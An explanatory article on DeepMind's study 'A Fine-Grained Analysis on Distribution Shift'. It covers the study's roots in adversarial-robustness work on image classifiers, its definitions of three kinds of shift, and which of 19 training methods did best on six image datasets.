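# DeepMind's study "A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift"

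## From adversarial examples to natural changes in data

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a label to a picture: "smiling", say, or "tumour". Engineers do not write its rules by hand. They give a neural network many labelled pictures and adjust its parameters until it makes few mistakes on them. The standard recipe, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

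$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its correct label, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM's guarantees hold only if the pictures the model is later used on come from the same distribution as the training pictures, with the same mix of subjects, cameras, places and lighting. The two distributions often differ. A model trained on scans from one set of hospitals may fail on scans from another, and a driverless car's vision system may fail in lighting that was missing from its training pictures. Any such difference between the training data and the data on which people test or use a model is called a distribution shift.

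*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) illustrates adversarial examples with a photograph of a sloth, which a classifier labels "three-toed sloth" with more than 99% confidence. Adding carefully calculated noise makes the same classifier label the image "race car", again with more than 99% confidence. The noise changes no pixel value by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person still sees a sloth. Someone has to compute such noise on purpose, whereas a new hospital scanner can cause errors without anyone intending it.

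In October 2021 Olivia Wiles, Sven Gowal, Florian Stimberg, Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, Ira Ktena, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Taylan Cemgil of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, released *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. The researchers defined three kinds of shift and trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. Some methods beat ERM, most often pretraining (training first on a large general dataset) and augmentation (adding altered or artificial pictures), but none was best in every case. Wiles and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the work at ICLR 2022, a leading machine-learning conference.

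Most of the study's seven authors had previously worked on adversarial examples. They do not explain in their papers why they moved to natural changes in data, so the connection is an inference from the methods they reused and the author lists.

### Searching for the worst case

This line of research begins with DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, led by Pushmeet Kohli, who had joined the company in 2017. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli said the group started from the idea that training examples only partly specify what a machine's makers want, and that somebody must check whether the machine has learned the intended behaviour or merely memorised the examples. In March 2019 the group's seven members were Kohli, Dvijotham, Gowal, Jonathan Uesato, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen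 Huang. Gowal and Dvijotham later co-wrote the 2021 study.

That month Kohli and colleagues described three lines of work. Adversarial testing means searching systematically for the input on which a model does worst. Many models that looked robust against weak attacks turned out to have an accuracy of essentially 0% against strong ones, so the strength of the search matters a great deal. Robust training teaches a model to handle the worst permitted input. In one version, interval bound propagation, the researchers pass a box containing every permitted variant of a picture through the network, layer by layer, and train the network to keep the worst possible output acceptable. Formal verification uses similar bounds to prove that no permitted input can break a stated property. The group's verification method never certifies a false property, though it can miss true ones.

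The post also discusses failures not caused by noise. Agents that navigated 3D mazes as well as people on average still failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones, and Kohli and colleagues concluded that designers need systems "secure against natural failures, not only against adversaries". They also called for a broader notion of adversarial example, because most work until then had focused on tiny perturbations of images.

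The obstacle to broadening it lies in the mathematics of adversarial training, the main defence. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, give the usual form, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

For each picture $x$, the inner part finds the change $\delta$ in the permitted set $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average of these worst losses. Solving the inner part exactly is intractable, so researchers approximate it by repeatedly nudging the pixels in the direction that increases the loss and pulling the result back inside $S$. Usually $S$ contains every change that alters no pixel value by more than a small amount, such as 8/255. This set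 is easy to define, but it leaves out most of the ways real photographs vary, such as in lighting or make-up.

### AdvMix: realistic changes in place of noise

In December 2019 members of the group, with Cemgil among their co-authors, proposed a different permitted set. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, called their method AdvMix and defined a semantic adversarial risk:

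$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t \in T} L(f_\theta(t(x)), y)\Big]$$

The formula is still an expected value of a maximum loss, but $t$ is now a transformation of the whole picture that does not change the correct label, such as recolouring a handwritten digit.

Nobody can list all such transformations, so the researchers took them from StyleGAN, a generative model that builds a picture from a set of numbers called latents. The latents that act at coarse resolution control features such as the pose of a face, while those at fine resolution mainly control the colour scheme. A user can combine the coarse latents of one picture with the fine latents of another. AdvMix first searches for latents that reproduce a given training picture. It keeps the coarse latents, draws random fine ones, and adjusts the fine ones by gradient ascent to maximise the classifier's loss, with up to five random starts.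 The classifier then trains on the resulting picture with the original label.

This procedure assumes that the fine latents do not affect the label. That is plausible for classifying smiles, but in a task where the label depends on colour, the procedure would train the classifier to ignore colour. Gowal and colleagues accept that the two kinds of variation can rarely be separated cleanly, because people do not always know which variations should matter.

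Their first test used Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in artificial colours. In the training set each digit had its own typical colour, so a classifier could do well there using colour alone. In the test set the colours were random. The researchers compared AdvMix with ERM, ordinary adversarial training, and RandMix, a control that draws fine latents at random instead of searching for the worst ones. AdvMix and RandMix beat the other methods at every strength of the correlation between digit and colour.

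AdvMix outperformed RandMix when StyleGAN had been trained on unbalanced data. With only red, green and blue digits and a simple linear classifier, RandMix reached 88.55% accuracy and AdvMix 85.07% when the colours in StyleGAN's training data were balanced. When 99.9% of StyleGAN's training digits were red, RandMix fell to 53.56% while AdvMix stayed at 85.00%. Random draws rarely produce a green digit in that case, but AdvMix's search for the worst case can still find one. The advantage was much smaller with a convolutional network and a full range of colours, where AdvMix reached 98.79% and RandMix 97.63% in the most biased condition.

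The second test used CelebA, a large collection of face photographs with attribute labels. On the "smiling" attribute, ERM scored 90.22%, RandMix 90.36% and AdvMix 92.29%. AdvMix's error rate was 7.71%, compared with 9.78% for ERM. This is a drop of about two percentage points, or the 21% relative reduction that the researchers highlight. AdvMix also beat the next best method by 0.9 to 1.4 points on three other attributes.

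CelebA provides weaker evidence about distribution shift than Color-MNIST does, because the researchers did not create a shift in it. They inferred from the improvement that the training and test photographs must differ slightly in style. RandMix also adds varied pictures but barely improved results on smiles, so extra variety alone does not explain the improvement. However, this comparison neither measures a shift nor shows that the method overcomes one.

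Gowal and colleagues also connected AdvMix to invariant risk minimisation, a method that learns from data collected in several known environments. They observed that the two approaches address closely related worst-case problems if each fine style is treated as a separate environment. Invariant risk minimisation later became one of the 19 methods in the 2021 study.

### Augmented and generated data

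Work on small perturbations continued alongside this. For their 2020 paper, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models, varying the loss, model size, extra data and other factors. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their best model kept about 57% accuracy under attack without extra data and about 66% with it. The gain over earlier work came from combining many small improvements. The 2021 study also compares existing techniques systematically, but on a far larger scale.

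The gap of almost nine points raised the question of whether researchers could make the missing data themselves. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) first revisited augmentation by hand-chosen rules, which earlier papers, including one of their own, had found useless in adversarial training. It did help once they also averaged the model's parameters over the course of training. When they pasted part of one picture into another, accuracy under attack reached 60.07%, and adding pictures from a generative model raised it to 64.20%.

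Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues took this further in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (October 2021). Adding images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set raised accuracy under attack from 57.14% to a record 66.10%. Part of that gain came from using more images and training for longer. The same network reached 63.58% with one million generated images and needed 100 million to reach 66.10%. The images were meant to supply more data that resembled the existing set as closely as possible, whereas AdvMix was meant to change the mix of colours or styles.

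The paper closest to the later study, *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, April 2021), concerned corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. Existing defences aimed at good average performance over random corruptions, while the adversarial literature aimed at the worst case. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues tried to reconcile the two. They passed each picture through a trained image-to-image network and searched for small changes to that network's weights that would make its output hardest to classify. In an appendix they related the method to AdvMix, with the weights in the role of the latents.

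Combining the worst-case search with two existing augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, reduced the mean error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures to 7.83%, a record. AugMix and DeepAugment already reached 7.99% without the search, so it improved this average very little. It helped much more against deliberate pixel changes, raising accuracy from 23.21% to 49.95% at the stronger of two attack levels.

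Calian and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set that represents natural shift. Adding DeepAugment to the other two methods lowered accuracy there from 90.35% to 87.35%, even though it reduced the error on corrupted pictures. The same method can help under one change in the data and hurt under another, as the 2021 study later found across many more methods.

### From the worst case to the average

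Wiles and colleagues study distribution shifts that don't involve an adversary. They describe each image by attributes, such as the shape and colour of an object, or whether a scan shows a tumour and which hospital it came from. They assume that a shift changes how often each combination of attributes occurs, but not what images with that combination look like. They then measure average accuracy on test data in which, ideally, all combinations are equally common.

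The two measures can differ sharply. For example, suppose a digit classifier is always right in nine colours and always wrong in green. Under semantic adversarial risk it fails on every digit, since every digit could be green, but its average accuracy is 90% on a test set with ten equally common colours. Average accuracy is closer to what a hospital would see if its mix of patients or scanners changed. However, it can be high even when the classifier fails completely on a small group, which semantic adversarial risk was designed to detect.

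The 2021 study kept the earlier work's aim of invariance, meaning that a classifier of shape, for example, should give the same answer whatever the colour. It also kept the use of generative models as a source of variation. In learned augmentation, a trained network called CycleGAN redraws a picture with a different colour or hospital style. The literature review lists AdvMix among the predecessors, but the 19 methods include neither AdvMix nor adversarial training on perturbed pictures, so the study does not directly test the group's earlier approach.

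| Date | Work | Authors who also signed the 2021 study | Kohli an author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Kohli and colleagues, post on testing, training and verification | Gowal, Dvijotham | Yes |
| December 2019 | Gowal and colleagues, AdvMix | Gowal, Cemgil, Dvijotham | Yes |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues, limits of adversarial training | Gowal | Yes |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues, data augmentation | Wiles, Gowal, Stimberg, Rebuffi | No |
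| April 2021 | Calian and colleagues, image corruptions | Wiles, Gowal, Stimberg, Rebuffi | No |
| October 2021 | Gowal and colleagues, generated data | Wiles, Gowal, Stimberg, Rebuffi | No |

Only Gowal co-wrote both the study and all of the other six papers. Cemgil and Dvijotham link the study to AdvMix, while Wiles, Stimberg and Rebuffi link it to the augmentation papers. Ktena co-wrote none of the six. Kohli, who by mid-2019 also ran DeepMind's science programme, is not an author of the study. The study therefore looks more like two sets of collaborators working together than the 2019 group's next project.

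*Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, February 2023), which Gowal again co-authored, treated adversarial perturbations as one case of distribution shift. A model soup is a weighted sum of the parameters of several networks. The researchers started from one adversarially trained network and fine-tuned copies of it, two for other types of attack and one for ordinary accuracy. They then tried 460 weightings on about 1,000 labelled images from each new dataset and kept the best.

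These tailored soups averaged 64.24% accuracy across ImageNet (a large photograph collection) and seven variants of it, compared with 55.84% for ordinary training and 56.09% for adversarial training. The comparison favours the soups because they used labelled examples from the new data. A single soup for all eight datasets averaged 59.46%, slightly below the 60.14% of AdvProp, an earlier method that trains on clean and adversarial pictures together. The best soups drew mostly on the ordinary network for datasets whose pictures resembled ImageNet, and mostly on the adversarially trained one for sketches or artistic renditions.

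## How the study defines three kinds of shift

Wiles and colleagues turn their description of pictures by attributes into a probability model. Each attribute has a finite number of possible values. One is the label, and the rest are nuisance attributes, which should not affect the prediction. If $x$ is the picture and $y^{1:K}$ stands for the values of its $K$ attributes, their joint distribution splits into two factors:

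$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\; p(x \mid y^{1:K})$$

The factor $p(y^{1:K})$ gives the frequency of each combination of attributes, and $p(x \mid y^{1:K})$ describes what pictures with that combination look like. This split follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any data. The study also assumes that only $p(y^{1:K})$ changes between training and test, an assumption that could be false. For example, collecting mostly blue ellipses and red hearts does not change what a blue ellipse looks like.

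The study's running example is dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes. The label is shape (ellipse, heart or square) and the nuisance attribute is colour (red, green or blue), which makes nine combinations, or cells. At test time every cell has probability 1/9, so no value is rare and colour does not help predict shape. The table gives one possible set of training frequencies for each shift.

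| Cells | Test | Spurious correlation | Low-data drift | Unseen data shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ellipse, green heart | 1/9 each | 1/3 each | 0.166 each | 1/6 each |
| Blue square | 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Blue ellipse, blue heart | 1/9 each | 0 | 0.001 each | 0 |
| Red heart, red square, green ellipse, green square | 1/9 each | 0 | 0.166 each | 1/6 each |

### The three definitions

In a spurious correlation, two attributes go together in training but are independent at test. Writing $y^l$ for the label and $y^a$ for the nuisance attribute, the condition for the values that go together is:

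$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a \mid y^l) > p_{\text{train}}(y^a)$$

With more than two attributes, both sides also condition on all the others. In the table, an ellipse is red with probability 1, while only a third of all training pictures are red. A classifier that predicts shape from colour alone therefore scores 100% in training. In the test set, each colour appears equally often with all three shapes, so the classifier is right in three of the nine cells, and its accuracy of one third is no better than guessing.

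When shape and colour are perfectly correlated in the training data, either could be the intended label. Wiles and colleagues therefore always add at least one picture from the uncorrelated distribution, and vary the number to make the shift milder or more severe.

Low-data drift means that some value $v$ of an attribute is much rarer in training than at test:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) \ll p_{\text{test}}(y^a = v)$$

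In the table, blue makes up 0.3% of the training pictures and a third of the test pictures. A classifier that is right on every red and green shape and wrong on every blue one scores 99.7% in training but 66.7% at test. Correcting those errors would barely reduce the average training loss, which is what ERM minimizes.

Unseen data shift is the extreme case, in which the rare value disappears from training altogether. It has three conditions:

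$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y^a = v) > 0, \qquad \big|\{u : p_{\text{train}}(y^a = u) > 0\}\big| > 1$$

The last condition requires at least two values of the attribute to appear in training. If blue is missing but red and green are present, a model can still learn that a heart remains a heart when its colour changes, which the data could not show if every training picture were red. Many other studies of generalisation to new data do not require this, so the problem defined here is somewhat easier than theirs.

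### Three remedies

The error that matters is the average loss on the test distribution. Because pictures within a cell look the same in training and at test, the test error is a sum over cells, and it can be rewritten in terms of training frequencies:

$$R_{\text{test}}(f) = \sum_{y^{1:K}} p_{\text{train}}(y^{1:K})\, W(y^{1:K})\; \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid y^{1:K}\big], \qquad W(y^{1:K}) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(y^{1:K})}{p_{\text{train}}(y^{1:K})}$$

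Weighted resampling draws each training picture with a probability proportional to its weight $W$. In the low-data example, each blue cell has weight (1/9)/0.001, or about 111, and each other cell has weight 0.67. Resampling restores the uniform mix, but it cannot add information. A training set of 10,000 pictures would contain about 30 blue ones, and those 30 would supply a third of all draws. A large network can memorise them without learning what blue hearts look like in other positions and sizes. If blue is absent, the weight is (1/9)/0, which is undefined, and there are no blue pictures to draw.

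The study's released code, *distribution shift framework*, uses a cruder rule. By default it draws half the examples from the common part of the data and half from the small part. For low-data drift in the shape-and-colour example, blue would make up half the draws instead of a third. For the spurious correlation, the rule weakens the correlation but doesn't remove it. The small part is a random sample of all nine cells, so a classifier that uses only colour would still be right on about two thirds of the draws.

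Augmentation instead tries to supply the missing pictures. If a generative model $\hat{p}(x \mid y^{1:K})$ imitates the true one, it can produce pictures for any cell at any rate. The classifier then trains on a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ is synthetic:

$$p_{\text{aug}} = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{reweight}} + \alpha\, \hat{p}(x \mid y^{1:K})\, p(y^{1:K})$$

Here $p_{\text{reweight}}$ is the resampled training data. Heuristic augmentation replaces the generative model with hand-chosen changes, such as random crops or altered colours. Altering colours can produce a blue heart even if the training data contained no blue. A generative model trained only on red and green pictures has no blue examples to learn from, but its images can still help the classifier learn that colour varies independently of shape.

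Representation learning splits the prediction into two steps. One part of the model turns the picture into internal features $z$, and another predicts the label from them:

$$p(y^l \mid x) = \int p(y^l \mid z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$$

If the features describe the causes of the picture, such as its shape, colour and position, they should remain useful when attribute frequencies change. Wiles and colleagues note that this depends on a good estimate of how often each $z$ truly occurs. Even perfect features would not be enough under a spurious correlation, because the part of the model that predicts the label still trains on the biased data. It can rely on colour even if shape and colour appear separately in $z$.

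### The 19 methods

The study assigns each method to one of these remedies, although the fit is sometimes loose.

| Remedy | Method | What it does | Uses attribute labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted resampling | ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet101, ViT, MLP | Standard training of five network designs | Only to set sampling rates |
| Weighted resampling | JTT | Gives more weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong | No |
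| Weighted resampling | BN-Adapt | Adjusts the network's normalisation statistics for each attribute value | Yes, even at test |
| Augmentation | ImageNet augmentation | Crops pictures and changes their colours at random | No |
| Augmentation | AugMix, RandAugment, AutoAugment | Combine operations from a fixed menu | No |
| Augmentation | CycleGAN | Redraws pictures with a different attribute value | Yes |
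| Representation learning | IRM | Seeks features for which one classifier is best at every attribute value | Yes |
| Representation learning | DeepCORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of features across attribute values | Yes |
| Representation learning | Domain MixUp | Blends pictures with different attribute values, along with their labels | Yes |
| Representation learning | DANN | Removes information about the attribute from the features | Yes |
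| Representation learning | SagNet | Removes information about style from the features | No |
| Representation learning | β-VAE | Learns to compress pictures without labels, then trains a classifier on the result | No |
| Representation learning | ImageNet pretraining | Starts from a network trained on ImageNet | No |

The "no" entries apply only to the method itself. In the released code, the sampling rule depends on the shift, not the method, so even a method that ignores attributes trains on data resampled by attribute. This makes the baseline stronger than plain ERM under spurious correlation and low-data drift. A hospital with no record of a nuisance attribute could still use JTT, heuristic augmentation or pretraining, but not the resampling.

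#### CycleGAN

Karan Goel and colleagues proposed the CycleGAN method in *Model Patching* (2020). They train a network to turn pictures from one subgroup of a class into pictures from another, then use those transformations to augment the classifier's training data. Wiles and colleagues leave out the special training objective from *Model Patching* to measure the effect of the augmentation alone. Most of their attributes have more than two values, so they use StarGAN, a single network that takes a picture and the desired attribute value as inputs.

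Three losses guide this network. A reconstruction loss encourages it to preserve the rest of the picture, a classification loss rewards outputs that show the requested attribute value, and an adversarial loss pushes it to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Once it has been trained, the researchers choose a random attribute value for each training picture, redraw the picture accordingly and keep the original label. The classifier sees only redrawn pictures. (One appendix gives $\alpha = 1$ for this step and another $\alpha = 0$, but only $\alpha = 1$ matches the description.)

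Redrawing a red ellipse in red, green or blue with equal probability removes the spurious correlation, because colour no longer predicts shape. But if nearly all blue training pictures are squares, the network that does the redrawing may learn to make an ellipse square whenever it makes it blue. The classifier would then receive a blue square labelled "ellipse". The network can learn to avoid this mistake mainly from the few training pictures in which colour and shape are uncorrelated.

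#### DANN

DANN adds a small network, the adversary, which tries to predict the nuisance attribute from the classifier's features. The main network minimises

$$L_c(l(z)) - \lambda_a L_a(g(z))$$

where $L_c$ is the error of the label predictor $l$, $L_a$ is the error of the adversary $g$, and $\lambda_a$ sets the balance between them. The adversary meanwhile trains to reduce $L_a$. If the main network wins this contest completely, its features contain nothing that helps to predict colour.

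Removing all information about colour is a reasonable aim when colour and shape are independent in training. Under a perfect spurious correlation, it conflicts with the main task, because any feature that reveals the shape also reveals the colour, so removing colour information removes shape information too. Resampling reduces this conflict but doesn't eliminate it while some correlation remains.

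#### JTT

In JTT ("Just Train Twice"), Wiles and colleagues train a model normally for half the training time and record which examples it gets wrong. For the other half, they multiply the loss on those examples by 20. If most errors come from rare groups, such as blue ellipses in a dataset where blue shapes are usually squares, JTT can find those groups without attribute labels.

JTT's fixed factor is small compared with the exact weights. Suppose the early model in the low-data example gets every blue picture wrong and every other picture right. Without any other resampling, multiplying the weight of its errors by 20 raises blue's share of the total weight from 0.3% to about 5.7%, still far below one third. JTT also gives extra weight to examples with wrong labels, and it cannot find errors on a colour that never appears.

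#### ImageNet pretraining

The researchers continue training all of the pretrained network's parameters on the new task. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer an explanation of when this should help. They study logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on training inputs that vary in only some directions. They prove that gradient descent, with a suitable step size, ends at the weights

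$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The term $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the training data. The other term is the part of the starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ that lies in directions the training data never cover.

In the released code, each shape is pure red, green or blue on a black background. If the training set contains no blue shapes, the blue channel of every training picture is zero, so a linear classifier's weights on that channel never change. Its behaviour on blue shapes then depends entirely on the starting values of those weights, and pretraining can provide useful ones. In directions that the training data do cover, the data alone determine the final weights, so any bias in the data remains regardless of the starting values.

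Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested this prediction on larger networks by altering ImageNet photographs. Pretraining added almost no robustness when a colour tint matched the label only in training, or when the class frequencies changed. Pretraining helped substantially when a tint appeared only in the test photographs, or when those photographs were upside down. They measured robustness as accuracy beyond what would be expected from a model's accuracy on ordinary data, so a model did not count as more robust just because it was more accurate overall.

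These results suggest that pretraining should help with unseen data shift and do little for a spurious correlation. Its effect on low-data drift is less clear. In the linear model, even a few blue pictures eventually correct the weights, yet Wiles and colleagues found pretraining the most consistent method under this shift. One possible reason is that they stopped training early based on validation accuracy, so their networks may have kept much of what they learned from ImageNet.

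### How much the framework covers

Wiles and colleagues call the three shifts building blocks and argue that, for a label and one nuisance attribute, combining them describes any distribution shift. The argument rests on another factorisation:

$$p(y^l, y^a) = p(y^l \mid y^a)\; p(y^a)$$

Low-data drift and unseen data shift change $p(y^a)$, the frequencies of the colours. A spurious correlation changes $p(y^l \mid y^a)$, the mix of shapes within each colour. A table with nine cells that sum to 1 has eight free numbers. Two set the colour frequencies, and six set the shape frequencies within the three colours, so changing both factors can produce any such table.

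The named shifts fit this argument less well than the factors do. Suppose 80% of the training pictures in each colour are squares. The mix of shapes within each colour has changed, but shape and colour are still independent, so there is no spurious correlation. The framework can describe this case only by treating the label as the attribute with rare values. The main experiments also apply one shift at a time, which is why *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls these shifts "unique".

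A more serious limit is that the table contains only frequencies. Suppose a new camera makes every picture darker. All nine cells can keep a probability of 1/9 while the pictures in each of them change, which violates the assumption that $p(x \mid y^{1:K})$ is fixed. The researchers could answer that the camera is simply another attribute. If $c$ is the camera, then

$$p(x \mid \text{shape}, \text{colour}) = \sum_c p(x \mid \text{shape}, \text{colour}, c)\; p(c \mid \text{shape}, \text{colour})$$

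If the list of attributes includes the camera, $c$, a new camera is just an unseen value of $c$. However, adding attributes in this way can defend the assumption against almost any counterexample. The experiments control only two attributes per dataset. If the camera is not one of them and the mix of cameras changes, the seemingly fixed relation between attributes and pictures changes too. *Moment Alignment* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that assume a particular causal structure, because unobserved common causes make such assumptions hard to verify.

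The attribute "hospital" can cover many differences at once, whereas red and blue differ in a single known way. Two hospitals may differ in their scanners, the staining of their tissue samples, their patients and the people who label the images. A model that has learned to ignore the differences among three hospitals may still be affected by whatever is peculiar to a fourth. If a hospital replaces its scanner, its images change under the same attribute value. Some links between hospital and disease are also real, since a specialist cancer centre sees more tumours. Evaluating a model on a uniform test set treats that link as an error to remove, even though using it could improve accuracy at those hospitals.

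Other researchers treat changes in the process that produces the data as a separate kind of shift. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes a change in how often a cause occurs from a change in how it produces its effects. More young users in a dataset would be a change in frequency, while a failed computing job that fills a column with empty values would be a change in process.

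The meaning of the label can also change. If two hospitals use different criteria for calling tissue a tumour, identical images can have different correct labels. Reweighting cells or redrawing stains cannot determine which criterion applies. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this concept shift and concludes that neither standard transfer learning nor conventional domain adaptation can guarantee generalisation under it.

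## What happened under each shift

To compare the 19 methods, Wiles and colleagues built the three shifts into six image datasets. They chose a label and a nuisance attribute in each dataset, then controlled how often their combinations appeared in training. The table gives the number of possible values in brackets, and its last column applies to low-data drift and unseen data shift.

| Dataset | Pictures | Label | Nuisance attribute | Values rare or absent in training |
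|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Computer-drawn shapes | Shape (3) | Colour (3) | 1 of 3 |
| MPI3D | Objects on a robotic arm | Shape (6) | Object colour (6) | 4 of 6 |
| Shapes3D | Shapes in a computer-drawn room | Shape (4) | Object colour (10) | 8 of 10 |
| SmallNORB | Toys | Category (5) | Viewing direction (18), or lighting (6) for spurious correlation | 14 of 18 |
| Camelyon17 | Cells from tissue samples | Tumour or no tumour (2) | Hospital (5) | 2 of 5 |
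| iWildCam | Wildlife photographed by fixed cameras | Animal (186) | Camera location (324) | 79 of 324 |

The researchers call the first four datasets synthetic, although MPI3D consists of real images. Camelyon17 and iWildCam come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts.

The shifts are much harsher in some datasets than in others. A classifier that gets every image in a rare colour wrong and all other images right would score 66.7% on the dSprites test set but only 20% on the Shapes3D test set.

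In each dataset, a number $N$ controls the difficulty. For a spurious correlation, the training set contains all the correlated pictures plus $N$ uncorrelated ones. For low-data drift, it contains all the pictures with common values plus $N$ with rare values. Setting $N$ to zero turns low-data drift into unseen data shift.

In the spurious-correlation version of Camelyon17, all the correlated pictures from three hospitals are free of tumours, and all those from the other two have them. A network could therefore do well in training by recognising a hospital's staining. In iWildCam, many animals never appear at many of the locations, so the researchers paired each animal with the place where it was most common, and no test set could contain all 60,264 animal-location combinations equally often.

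### The baseline and the training runs

The baseline is a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, trained with weighted resampling but without pretraining or augmentation. The researchers used the 18-layer version for the four simpler datasets and the 50-layer version for Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Most of the other methods train the same network differently.

The researchers ran every experiment with five random seeds, which change the random choices made in training. Under spurious correlation and low-data drift, the set of $N$ pictures also changed with each seed. For each seed, they tried up to eight combinations of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and kept the model with the best validation accuracy.

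This budget allowed some methods more attempts than others. The baseline's only such setting is the learning rate, which has three candidate values, so it got three attempts. DANN has 12 possible combinations and could get up to eight attempts, which left some combinations untried. Wiles and colleagues say that larger searches might improve the results, and they present theirs as representative of each method.

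One level of difficulty required at most 4,560 models (19 methods, six datasets, five seeds and eight combinations). The total exceeded 85,000 because the researchers repeated the comparison for many values of $N$ and added tests with wrong labels and smaller datasets.

"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" presents effect sizes in charts and gives no percentages in the text. For spurious correlation and low-data drift, the main charts show the percentage change from the baseline, averaged over datasets and seeds. A method can therefore do worse than the baseline on some datasets and still show an average gain. For example, a method that gained 20% on each of the four simpler datasets and lost 5% on each of the other two would show an average gain of about 12%.

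### Spurious correlation

Under spurious correlation, the learned augmentation method CycleGAN consistently had the largest average gain. ImageNet augmentation (random crops and colour changes) and ImageNet pretraining also consistently beat the baseline. In the blog post *Distribution Shift in Practice*, Nabiev describes CycleGAN's gain as strong at every value of $N$, even when the correlation was extreme.

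CycleGAN's advantage over resampling makes sense when $N$ is small. If $N$ is 10 on dSprites, only about seven training pictures break the link between shape and colour. Resampling just repeats those pictures, whereas CycleGAN can recolour every training picture. The average results suggest that any accidental changes to the shape did not cancel this benefit.

The gain from pretraining is harder to explain, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit to robustness in a similar case. But they adjusted for accuracy on ordinary data, while Wiles and colleagues counted any improvement on the test set. Wiles and colleagues also included some uncorrelated images in training and sampled them often, and a pretrained network may learn more from a few examples than an untrained one. Still, pretraining did not help under spurious correlation on Camelyon17.

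Nabiev describes the gains from the domain generalisation algorithms (IRM, DeepCORAL, domain MixUp, DANN and SagNet) as mostly small and inconsistent under spurious correlation. DANN, the best of them overall, helped more under the other two shifts. This is consistent with the conflict that arises in its training objective when the label and the nuisance attribute are correlated.

### Low-data drift

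Pretraining consistently did best under low-data drift. CycleGAN, ImageNet augmentation and most of the domain generalisation algorithms gave smaller average gains. According to Nabiev, the β-VAE and the heuristic augmentations other than ImageNet augmentation did comparatively badly.

Shapes3D shows how little information the rare examples can contain. Its eight rare colours and four shapes make 32 combinations, so if $N$ is 10, at least 22 of them never appear in training, and resampling cannot supply the missing combinations. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from photographs of many objects in many colours. Wiles and colleagues suggest that its features may therefore ignore changes in colour, scale and position.

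CycleGAN's gains were smaller under low-data drift than under spurious correlation, possibly because its redrawing network has to learn what a rare colour or an unfamiliar hospital looks like from the same few examples as the classifier. When colour and shape are correlated, the training set still contains plenty of pictures in every colour.

Pretraining was also more dependable under this shift than under the other two. The cases where the researchers say it did not help were on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, under spurious correlation and unseen data shift.

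### Unseen data shift

For unseen data shift, the main chart ranks the methods from 1 to 19 for each dataset and seed. Pretraining and ImageNet augmentation ranked highest overall, and DANN, CycleGAN and the other heuristic augmentations also did consistently well. Ranks do not show the size of a difference, since a method can come first by a tenth of a percentage point or by 20 points.

The overall ranking also depends heavily on the simpler datasets. Six datasets and five seeds give 30 rankings, and 20 of them come from dSprites, MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB. A method that came first in all 20 would have a median rank of 1 even if it came last on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

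The best method varied by dataset. Pretraining did best on the four simpler datasets. On Camelyon17, where the test images came from a hospital not included in training, augmentation or DANN did best. On iWildCam, where the test images came from new camera locations, two of the plain network architectures, ViT and MLP, did best.

Network size does not explain the iWildCam result. ViT, a vision transformer, was the largest network in the study, with about 86 million parameters. The ResNet50 has about 24 million, and the smallest network, a simple four-layer MLP, has about 3 million. ViT was difficult to train, and iWildCam was the only dataset on which it did best. Wiles and colleagues found no general rule linking network size to performance, and they warn that pretraining all the networks could change their ranking.

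### Why the best method varied

Augmentation helps when it imitates a real difference between training and test images. Random colour changes ("colour jitter") were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where the unseen attribute is colour, but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17.

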